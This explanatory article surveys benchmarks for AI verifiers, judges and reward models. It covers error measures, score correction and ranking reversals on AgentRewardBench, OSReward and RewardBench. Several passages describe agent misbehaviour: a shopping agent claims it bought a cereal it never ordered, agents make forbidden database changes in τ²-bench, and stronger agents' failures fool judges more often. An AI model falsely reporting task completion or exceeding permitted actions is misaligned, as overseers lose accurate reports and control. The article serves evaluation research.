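# Benchmarks for verifiers and reward models

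## What verifiers and reward models do, and how their errors are counted

A verifier is any procedure for judging whether an attempt at a task succeeded. A reward model is a model whose scores developers use to pick among outputs or to train another model. Developers rely on both when they build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions in an environment such as a web browser or a computer. Agents can produce attempts much faster than people can check them. Labeling and re-checking 1,019 attempts for *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took roughly 800 hours of human work.

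Some tasks are simple to check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run generated code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, contrast such tasks with creative writing, open-ended questions and long agent interactions, where several outcomes may be acceptable. Even a simple task like shopping on a website can be hard to check.

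### One shopping task, three verifiers

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) contains 910 tasks on a self-hosted shop, classifieds site and forum. In one shop task, the agent must buy the cheapest cereal in the Cereals category that has a graphic character on its box. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes one agent's attempt at this task.

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation of the page, usually a screenshot or a text outline of its contents, and produces reasoning and an action, such as a click. The browser carries out the action, and the changed page becomes the next observation. The record of these steps is called the trajectory. Lù and colleagues write it as o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where o stands for an observation, r for the agent's stated reasoning and a for an action. Assessing the attempt also requires the user's instruction. In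 the cereal run, the agent found a box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart and reported that it had found the cheapest matching cereal. The attempt failed because the agent stopped without placing the order.

A scripted grader is a verifier written as code for one task. In VisualWebArena, such a script can open a page after the agent has finished, extract text or an image, and check it. For the task of buying the least expensive red blanket, Koh and colleagues' script opens the shop's latest order and checks for one product code and the word "Red". A similar script for the cereal would find no order for Cocoa Puffs and reject the run, whatever the agent had reported. But somebody has to write a check for every task and foresee every acceptable result. *WebArena* (2023), the benchmark that VisualWebArena extends, includes an exact-match check that gives a point only to an answer identical to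 the stored one, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence scores zero. Sometimes there are too many acceptable results to list, as when the task is to buy a green hoodie for under $10. Koh and colleagues' scripts then use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to answer a question about the product image.

A judge is a verifier made up of a language or vision-language model and a prompt telling it to read the attempt and decide whether it succeeded. The prompt that Lù and colleagues wrote contains the user's goal, every action with the agent's reasoning, and the final page, and it asks, among other things, whether the actions achieved the goal. The attraction of a judge is that one prompt works for every task. On the cereal run, the judge returned a verdict of success, with the explanation that the agent had identified and purchased the cereal.

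A trained reward model takes the same kind of input, but its developers have adjusted its weights using many attempts with known or presumed verdicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes reward models as learned functions that predict a numerical score for human preference or the quality of the work. OS-Shepherd, which Sun and colleagues trained on nearly 100,000 judgements of trajectories, gives a verdict of success or failure. Part of its training targets runs in which the agent reports completing a task it did not complete, as in the cereal example. This training makes a correct rejection more likely but does not guarantee it. The larger of the two OS-Shepherd models still accepted about 14% of the failed runs in OSReward.

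These categories overlap. A prompted judge becomes a reward model when someone uses its verdicts to train a model, and a scripted grader can also supply reward.

Developers use a verifier's verdicts in three ways, all of which appear in both Lù and colleagues and *VeriCUA* (2026). They score an agent on a benchmark by the share of its runs that the verifier accepts. They train another model to imitate the accepted runs. They also use the verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, the verifier scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

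### Outcomes, steps and preferences

The verdict on the cereal run was an outcome verdict, a yes or no on whether the user's goal was met. A process verdict is about how well the agent carried out the work. To show the difference, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall before it can add it to the cart. The outcome is a failure because the user gets nothing, but the agent earns full process credit because the obstacle was outside its control. Their process score is the total points earned divided by the total points available, counting only the criteria that apply to the task. Nothing blocked the agent in the cereal run, so by these rules it would also lose process points for skipping the checkout.

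Other researchers use "process" for verdicts on single steps. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the run will succeed. By that standard, putting the cereal in the cart was a correct step, even though the run failed. Step-level verdicts matter mostly for training. Pan and colleagues explain that an outcome reward arrives only at the end of a run and doesn't show which of the many earlier actions deserved it, while step rewards arrive during the run.

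All of these verdicts are absolute, meaning the verifier judges one attempt by itself. A pairwise verifier receives two attempts and picks the better one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that pairwise comparisons inherently produce balanced labels, so plain accuracy is a suitable measure for them. It is often unsuitable for absolute verdicts. However, a preference cannot establish that either attempt completed the task. If two runs were supposed to buy cereal and both stopped at the cart, the verifier may prefer the tidier one even though neither made the purchase.

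### The two-by-two table

To find out how often a verifier errs, researchers run it on attempts that already carry a reference label, usually a human one, and count its verdicts against those labels. Take an invented set of 100 trajectories, of which 40 truly succeeded and 60 failed. The base rate, meaning the share of true successes, is 40%. A somewhat lenient judge produces these counts:

| | Label: success | Label: failure | Total |
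|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 true positives (TP) | 18 false positives (FP) | 54 |
| Judge rejects | 4 false negatives (FN) | 42 true negatives (TN) | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Every common measure comes from the four inner cells.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that match the label | (TP + TN) / all | 78/100 = 78% |
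| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | TP / (TP + FP) | 36/54 = 67% |
| Recall | share of true successes that the judge accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 36/40 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of true failures that the judge accepts | FP / (FP + TN) | 18/60 = 30% |
| False negative rate | share of true successes that the judge rejects | FN / (TP + FN) | 4/40 = 10% |
| Negative predictive value | share of rejected runs that truly failed | TN / (TN + FN) | 42/46 = 91% |
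| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and the share of true failures that the judge rejects | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.57 |

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement, which equals the accuracy, 0.78. pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and labeller each kept their overall share of "success" verdicts but gave them independently of each other. The judge accepts 54% of runs and the labeller marks 40% as successes, so both would say "success" in 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.216 of cases and both "failure" in 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.276. That makes pₑ = 0.492, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.492) / (1 − 0.492), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

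Papers use different terms for the same measures. "Sensitivity" and "success recall" both mean recall, and "specificity" and "fail recall" both mean one minus the false positive rate. It is more troublesome when the false positive rate is confused with one minus precision, the share of accepted runs that are wrong. In the example, both have 18 wrongly accepted runs as the numerator, but the false positive rate divides by the 60 failed runs, while one minus precision divides by the 54 accepted runs. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that another dataset's annotators had marked as successes, considered 8 of them failures, and reported a false positive rate of about 0.27. Strictly, this is one minus precision, because the denominator is the number of accepted runs.

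Accuracy is the easiest of these numbers to misread. A judge that rejects every run without looking would score 60% on the invented set, because 60 of the runs failed, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its kappa 0. In the hard subset of OSReward, about 70% of the runs are failures, and the best of the 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested as judges reached 69.7% accuracy, about what a judge would score by rejecting every run. The model's balanced accuracy was also 69.7%, which shows, as accuracy alone could not, that it told successes from failures better than chance.

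Precision has a different weakness, which is that it changes with the base rate. Suppose the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades runs on harder tasks, where only 10 in 100 succeed. It accepts 9 of those 10, and 27 of the 90 failures. Precision drops from 67% to 25%, and kappa from 0.57 to 0.28. Balanced accuracy stays at 80%, which is largely why Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing judges. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, an older statistic equal to recall minus the false positive rate (0.60 in the example). The measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) writes J as one minus the sum of the two error rates.

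Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should be measured against the truth. The objection is sound when the truth is known, but human labels on trajectories are often disputable. Kappa then has a practical advantage, because it can also be computed between two human annotators. Rosset and colleagues use it this way, comparing the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other.

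### Which errors matter for which use

Someone who scores agents needs both error rates, because false positives raise the measured success rate and false negatives lower it. With the judge in the example, the measured rate would be 54% when the true rate is 40%.

Precision matters most when a judge filters training data. The judge in the example would pass 54 runs into the training set, and 18 of them would teach the new model to do the task wrong. Discarding 4 good runs would only reduce the amount of data. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure with this use in mind, and *CUARewardBench* adds that more sampling can make up for discarded runs, while wrong labels do direct harm. It proposes asking three combinations of model and prompt and accepting a verdict only when all three agree. Compared with the best single judge in its tests, this method raised precision from 82.9%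 to 89.8% but lowered recall from 77.0% to 56.8%. That is probably a good trade when there are plenty of runs to filter.

Which judge is better can therefore depend on what it is used for. Collot and colleagues give a case with 1,000 labelled responses, 200 of them positive. Judge A marks 70 responses as positive and is wrong about 20 of them. Judge B marks 40, all correctly. A has slightly higher balanced accuracy (0.61 to B's 0.60), and they argue that it is the right choice for comparing the models that wrote the responses. B is the better choice for keeping only the positives as training data.

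In reinforcement learning, rejected runs also affect training. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method described by Yang and colleagues, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less so. A false negative therefore wastes a good run and can also push the agent away from behaviour that worked. *CUARewardBench* therefore reports negative predictive value alongside precision. Lù and colleagues put more weight on the accepted runs, which they regard as the primary signal for many of these algorithms. On either view, the main problem with the lenient judge in the example is its acceptances, a third of which are wrong, compared with 9% of its rejections.

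### From chatbot answers to trajectories

Researchers first tested model judges on chatbot answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues proposed using language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Lù and colleagues report that Zheng's judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time. In 2024 Nathan Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, a benchmark for the reward models used with language models.

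Judges for web agents appeared in the same year. The WebVoyager benchmark included a judge that agreed with human annotators 85.3% of the time on 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, according to Rosset and colleagues. Jiayi Pan and colleagues tested four judges on WebArena runs, and the best reached 80.6% accuracy. The reference labels came from WebArena's own scripts, so a correct judgment would be counted as an error whenever the script was wrong.

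Benchmarks built to test judges on trajectories against human labels began to appear in 2025. AgentRewardBench was released that April with 1,302 web trajectories, and CUARewardBench in October with 272 trajectories from desktop software. In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, whose 246 web trajectories have separate human labels for outcome and process. OSReward followed in July 2026 and covers the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows.

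## Why measuring the judge is a separate problem from measuring the agent

The share of an agent's runs that a judge accepts depends on how often the agent succeeds and on how often the judge errs. Running the agent on more tasks gives a steadier number but doesn't separate the two. Separating them requires comparing the judge's verdicts with a reference.

### The observed success rate

An accepted run is either a success that the judge recognised or a failure that it let through. Write θ for the agent's true success rate, TPR for the judge's true positive rate (the same thing as its recall) and FPR for its false positive rate. The observed success rate q is then

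q = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

The lenient judge from the previous section has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. If an agent truly succeeds 30% of the time, the judge rightly accepts 0.30 × 0.9 = 27% of its runs and wrongly accepts 0.70 × 0.3 = 21%, so the agent appears to succeed 48% of the time. If another agent truly succeeds 40% of the time, the judge rightly accepts 36% of its runs and wrongly accepts 18%, for an apparent success rate of 54%. The measured gap between the agents is six points, although the true gap is ten.

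Rearranging the formula gives q = FPR + J × θ, where J is Youden's J, or TPR minus FPR (0.6 here). So q is 30% when θ is zero and rises by 0.6 points for each point of true success.

| True success rate | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Observed success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% | 27% | 21% | 48% | 56% |
| 40% | 36% | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% | 90% |
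| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% | 96% |

This judge overrates every agent below 75% and underrates every agent above it. At 75%, its two kinds of error cancel out, so the score is correct even though 15% of the verdicts are wrong. A correct average score therefore does not show that the judge is accurate on individual runs.

Precision changes with the base rate, as the last column shows, so a precision figure applies only to a particular judge on a particular population of attempts. The 67% measured on the 40% agent does not apply to the 30% agent.

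The narrower gap also means that, with independent samples, telling the 30% agent from the 40% agent takes about three times as many runs with this judge as with perfect labels.

### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

An observed 48% becomes (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 30%, the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and researchers who evaluate AI systems now use it under their names.

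In practice the error rates are estimates, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in them. Suppose they come from the 100 labelled runs of the previous section, 40 successes and 60 failures. The standard error is then about 5 points for the TPR and 6 for the FPR. A corrected score of 40% would therefore have a standard error of about 7 points, or a 95% interval from roughly 27% to 53%, and having the judge grade more runs would not narrow it. If the labellers had instead labelled 100 runs of the agent being evaluated and counted its successes, the standard error would have been about 5 points. The correction is useful mainly when one labelled set can be used for many agents.

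That kind of reuse assumes that the judge errs equally often on every agent. But a judge reads trajectories, and different agents produce different trajectories. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive what happens when the assumption is false. If the new agent's error rates differ from the borrowed ones by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, the corrected score is off by

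[θ × ΔTPR + (1 − θ) × ΔFPR] / J

For example, if the judge accepts 40% of the second agent's failures instead of 30% because they look more convincing, the observed rate rises to 60%, and the correction returns 50% for an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues supplied the correction with the exact average error rates of the calibration runs. The corrected rates were still off by up to 24.5 points, and they didn't rank the agents correctly in any of 250 repetitions.

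Results on real agents are no better. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judge code patches by 35 agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses real GitHub issues, and software tests decide whether a patch works. For 20 pairs of an older and a newer agent, Li corrected the newer agent's score using error rates measured on the older one. The average error in the estimated difference between the two agents' scores was 3.8 points without the correction and 19.5 points with it. The correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. Sampling noise explains some of the increase, because the correction divides by J, and dividing by a small J amplifies noise. The judges' typical J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38. But when Li simulated judges that treat all agents alike, the correction multiplied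 the error by about 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

### Estimates that put bounds on the judge's errors

Where the problem is that the rates are uncertain, not that they differ between agents, evaluators can restrict them to a plausible range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from a small set of outputs with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, searches for the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates that together make all these labels most probable. The error rates may move only within fixed bounds. (Because the method estimates failures, a "true positive" there is a failure that the judge correctly flags. The arithmetic is otherwise the same.)

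Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds for each rate from the human-labelled set. They begin with all values equally likely, update on the counts, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. In the running example, with 100 labelled runs, the FPR would have to lie between about 24% and 37% and the TPR between about 82% and 94%. An observed rate of 54% is then compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 52%, and the method picks the value that best fits all the labels.

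Tighter bounds make the estimate less variable, but they are more likely to exclude the judge's true error rates and so bias the estimate. Mean squared error fell modestly, by up to about 9% against comparable methods and by up to about 30% in a version that lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence. It fell most where human labels were scarce. Both sets of labels have to be for outputs of the model under evaluation, so the method doesn't justify using error rates measured on another agent.

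When the labelled runs leave out a whole kind of trajectory, such as very long ones, Ameur and colleagues report a range for the agent's overall success rate that allows for every possible success rate on the missing kind. In their example, 20% of the agent's runs were of the missing kind, and the range was 44.5% to 64.5%, which included the true rate of 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

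Li and Ameur and colleagues both prefer the more direct remedy of having people label a random sample of the current agents' runs. In Ameur and colleagues' version, a model first predicts each run's success from the judge's verdict and features of the trajectory. For each run in the human sample, the evaluator adds to the prediction the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability of choosing that run. The average over all runs is unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the evaluator set that probability. In the four-agent comparison, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

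A good judge still narrows the interval, but only slightly when the agents perform similarly. With 80 labelled tasks, the judges' verdicts narrowed Li's interval for the difference between two coding agents by about 5%.

### When a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge has the same TPR and FPR on agents A and B. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

q_A − q_B = (FPR + J × θ_A) − (FPR + J × θ_B) = J × (θ_A − θ_B)

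The false positive rate cancels in the observed difference. A judge that is better than chance accepts successes more often than failures, so J is above zero and the observed difference has the same sign as the true one. J is at most 1, so the observed difference can be smaller than the true one but not larger. This holds for long-run rates, but in a finite set of runs, a six-point gap is more likely than a ten-point gap to reverse by chance.

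The judge can therefore reverse the agents' order in the long run only if its error rates differ between them. Li shows that the observed difference is then J × (θ_A − θ_B) plus a second term, θ_A × ΔTPR + (1 − θ_A) × ΔFPR, where J is the judge's J on agent B and each Δ is the rate on A minus the rate on B. The order flips when the second term has the opposite sign from the first and is larger in magnitude. A small difference in error rates can be enough. If the judge in the example accepts 39% of the weaker agent's failures instead of 30%, that agent's observed rate becomes 27% + 0.70 × 39% = 54.3%, just ahead of the stronger agent's 54%.

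A judge can rank two agents in the wrong order even if it treats them alike on every task. The agents succeed on different tasks, and the judge may be poor at recognising success on those that only the better agent solves.

Graders can produce such differences for mundane reasons. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered grading, so the system recorded about half of its runs as failures without scoring them. In effect, the grader had a much higher false negative rate for that agent. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

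Prompted judges can also rank two agents in the wrong order. τ-bench is a benchmark of customer-service conversations that scores an agent by the final state of a database. By that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of the retail conversations that Li examined and GPT-4o in 62.0%. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, however, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1. Three other judges ranked the agents correctly but exaggerated the gap.

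At least part of the explanation is a rule in the benchmark's policy that an agent should not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o broke it about once in every two such conversations. The database score does not measure compliance with the rule. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited it in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge was arguably right to enforce the policy, in which case it and the database check were measuring different things.

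### The reversal on WebArena

AgentRewardBench contains a well-known case in which both a scripted grader and a judge disagree with human experts about which of two agents is better. On the WebArena tasks in its test set, Lù and colleagues report these success rates:

| Source of the verdicts | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42.3% (33 tasks) | 33.3% (26 tasks) | 7 tasks |
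| WebArena's scripts | 25.6% (20 tasks) | 29.5% (23 tasks) | −3 tasks |
| GPT-4o judge | 50.0% (39 tasks) | 52.6% (41 tasks) | −2 tasks |

The counts follow from the percentages. All six percentages are consistent with 78 tasks per agent and with no other number up to 100, the size of the dataset's full WebArena sample.

With so few tasks, GPT-4o may not be the better agent on WebArena. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that exactly one of them solved help show which is better. GPT-4o's seven-task lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were at most nine such tasks, split eight to one or seven to zero. If there were 21, split 14 to 7, a lead at least this large would arise by chance 19% of the time. Qwen's leads of three and two tasks would not be significant under any split.

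Chance could also explain both reversals, even if the scripts and the judge had the same error rates for both agents. Across all four agents in the dataset, the scripts accepted about 54% of the successful WebArena runs and 9% of the failed ones, while the judge accepted about 89% and 24%. If those rates applied equally to GPT-4o and Qwen, GPT-4o would lead on average by about three tasks under the scripts and five under the judge. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of that lead would be nearly five tasks in both cases. Qwen would then come out ahead about one time in five under the scripts and one time in seven under the judge, so neither reversal on these 78 tasks is strong evidence that the grader favoured Qwen.

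The two cases differ on the full test set of 300 tasks, which adds four other benchmarks. The experts again rate GPT-4o higher, by 31.3% to 22.3%. The judge now does too, by 35.3% to 31.7%, but Qwen still scores higher under the scripts, by 19.5% to 16.3%. If each benchmark's scripts had erred equally often on both agents, GPT-4o's expected lead would have been about 11 tasks, with a standard deviation of about seven. Qwen instead led by nine or ten tasks, about three standard deviations from that expectation. Chance is a poor explanation for this, even allowing for the pair being singled out because its result was striking.

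Reversals are uncommon in this dataset. Li compared all 15 of its evaluators on all six pairs of agents and found the wrong order in 4 of 90 cases. In one, the scripts reversed GPT-4o and Qwen. In the other three, versions of a GPT-4o mini judge put GPT-4o above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the experts had ahead by only 1.7 points. Those two agents are at the top of the table, so their order decides which agent wins. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, uses this as an example of how changing the source of the labels can change the winner.

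### What a test of the judge needs

The unit in an agent benchmark is a task the agent attempts, while the unit in a test of a judge is a verdict on one finished run. Verdicts on several agents' runs of the same task aren't independent, because whatever makes one run hard to judge often affects the others. Ni (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, asked what share of runs a judge could decide alone while keeping its error rate under a set limit. A calculation that treated the runs as independent put the share as high as 98%, but the error exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamplings of the tasks. Adding more agents on the same few tasks therefore helps less than it would if the runs were independent.

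The test also needs a reference from outside the judge, because a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in several ways. A judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring 56.2% of the time. In 11 of the conversations, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of them, while a simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11.

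The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im had two people label 120 of the conversations to check it. Li ran a similar check on SWE-bench by showing GPT-5.5 the maintainers' fix but not the test result. GPT-5.5's verdict differed from the test result on 23% of the sampled patches that failed the tests but that most of the judges accepted. Some of the judges' apparent false positives may therefore be errors in the tests.

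Researchers want the tasks in an agent benchmark to represent the intended use. To measure a judge, they need enough successful runs and enough failed ones, because they estimate the true positive rate only from the successes and the false positive rate only from the failures. If an agent succeeds in 10% of a hundred runs, they have only ten runs for estimating the true positive rate.

The failures also have to be plausible. A run that crashes on the first page is easy to reject, and a test full of such runs will make a judge look strict. Li found that judges in AgentRewardBench accepted 13.0% of the failures on tasks that both agents in a pair failed, but 21.8% of the failures on tasks that the other agent solved. The second kind of task determines which agent is better. Some of the difference may come from errors in the expert labels, which are probably more common on those tasks.

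Researchers can also create plausible failures deliberately. For each of 109 grading criteria, *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, pairs a correct solution with a copy into which the task's author inserted an unambiguous but not obvious violation. Its judge missed 3.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the correct solutions. These pairs show which criteria the judge can apply, but not how often it will err on the mistakes agents really make, so the benchmark's developers also tested the judge on real attempts. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) likewise recommends both a pilot comparison with humans and control submissions.

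### How each measurement goes out of date

An agent benchmark stops being useful for ranking when the best agents score nearly the same. This has happened to SWE-bench Verified. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the two leading entries each solve 396 of its 500 issues, six more come within 14 issues of that total, and the data do not show which agent is better in any of the 29 comparisons tested at the top. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports similar ties between neighbouring agents on two other leaderboards.

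Judges also have more trouble ranking agents when the top ones are close in quality. In *GAUGE* (2026), four judges ranked 25 customer-service agents much as a verifiable pass rate did, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but did worse among the 11 agents that were nearly equal. A high correlation across agents of widely varying quality is weak evidence that a judge can make the close comparisons developers usually care about.

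When an agent benchmark becomes too easy, adding harder tasks can make it useful again. A judge benchmark consists of recorded runs, and it can become too easy when judges improve. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests how many known errors a model finds in policy evaluation papers. The best result rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

A benchmark for judges can also go out of date even if the judges don't change, because the agents that produced its runs become outdated. The runs in AgentRewardBench come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which are now old models. Newer agents' failures are harder to detect. When GPT-6 Sol judged Li's 35 coding agents, its false positive rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage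 points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. The pattern held for eight further agents built on different software. These correlations don't establish why stronger agents' failures are more convincing, but they mean that a judge's error rate on last year's agents probably underestimates its error rate on this year's, even if no one has trained an agent against that judge.

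## Benchmarks that test judges on single answers and reasoning steps

In the older and more widely used benchmarks for judges and reward models, each item consists of a question and one or more written answers, with no agents involved. Researchers compare the judge's verdict with a label, which is based either on which answer somebody said they preferred or on a correct answer the researchers already know.

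What a judge's score means depends on where the benchmark's labels come from. When the labels are human preferences, the score measures how often the judge agrees with the people who gave them. Those people disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge falls short of 100%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues note in *RewardBench* (2024) that accuracy on some older preference sets tops out between 60% and 70% for this reason. When the labels come from known correct answers, a score below 100% reflects errors by the judge or in the answer key.

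### Chosen and rejected answers

Each item in RewardBench has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. This format comes from the way developers train reward models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model until its scores predict the choices. If r is the model's score for an answer, the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

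This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Lambert and colleagues test a reward model by having it score the two answers separately. They count a win if the chosen answer scores higher, by any margin. A model that gave random scores would win 50% of the time.

The benchmark's four main sections contain 2,985 pairs:

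- Chat has 358 pairs, mostly with a clear difference in quality. Some set GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.
- Chat Hard has 456 pairs. Many of the rejected answers look good but respond to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety has 740 pairs, which test whether the reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and helpful replies to harmless requests that contain alarming words.
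- Reasoning has 1,431 pairs, which set correct code against code with bugs, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against incorrect solutions by a model.

A fifth section, made up of older preference sets, counts half as much in the final score.

The term "preference" is somewhat misleading, because in much of RewardBench the rejected answer has a fault that anyone with the right knowledge could check. A high score there means the model detects such faults. The best open model in the 2024 results, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older preference sets. The 74.3 isn't necessarily a worse performance, because disagreement among annotators lowers the highest achievable score on those sets.

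Some of the high scores may also have come from shortcuts. When the two answers come from a strong model and a weak one, a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. In the mathematics pairs, a person wrote the chosen solution and a model wrote the rejected one, which offers a similar clue. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also note in *JudgeBench* that the best models had reached 97% on the reasoning pairs. They suspect contamination, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, which supplied the mathematics pairs.

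### RewardBench 2 and the choice among four answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to be a harder test made from new material. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots and agreed to share. Earlier benchmarks mostly took their prompts from tests that developers also use on finished language models, so a reward model could have seen them in training. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty such tests. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after further checks. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote some.

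| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong answers contain factual errors, often subtle ones | Two language models that must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Wrong answers break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program that checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answers reach an incorrect result | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
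| Safety | 450 | Wrong answers comply with a request that the model should decline | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to an altered version of the question | The way the answers were produced |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, and the others are wrong | Manual check |

The Factuality labels are the weakest of these for testing judges. Malik and colleagues only spot-checked them, so a judge with the same knowledge gaps as the two labelling models would get credit for repeating their mistakes.

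In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones, so random scoring would earn credit 25% of the time. This low chance level makes it easier to distinguish a weak model from random guessing, which is useful in the hardest domains.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. One prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a model scores "red" 5.0, "green" 4.4, "blue" 4.1 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.8. The model passes the first part of the test because every right answer scores higher than the wrong one. The second part requires the gap between right and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the right ones. The model fails this part because the gap between "blue" and "brown" is 0.3, while the spread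 from "blue" to "red" is 0.9. In training, such a model would reward a switch from "blue" to "red" more than a switch from "brown" to "blue". The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two parts.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, but some of the drop is due to the change from pairs to groups of four. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a reward model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs would pick it in about 78% of groups of four. This is higher than the 0.9³ = 73% expected if the three comparisons in each group were independent, because a right answer with an unusually high score tends to beat all its rivals. In this example, the format would explain about 12 points of a 20-point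 drop, and harder material the rest.

Format can matter even more for weaker models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small judge scores 76.9% on RewardBench and 54.4% on RewardBench 2. By the same calculation, 77% on pairs corresponds to about 56% on groups of four, so the change in format may explain nearly all of this judge's drop. The calculation is rough because both benchmarks average over very different domains.

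Malik and colleagues report a top score of 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, much larger general models prompted as judges, scored 79.5% and 76.5%. In June 2026, *Skill-RM*, which gives a general model a reusable procedure for evaluating answers, raised the top score to 85.0%.

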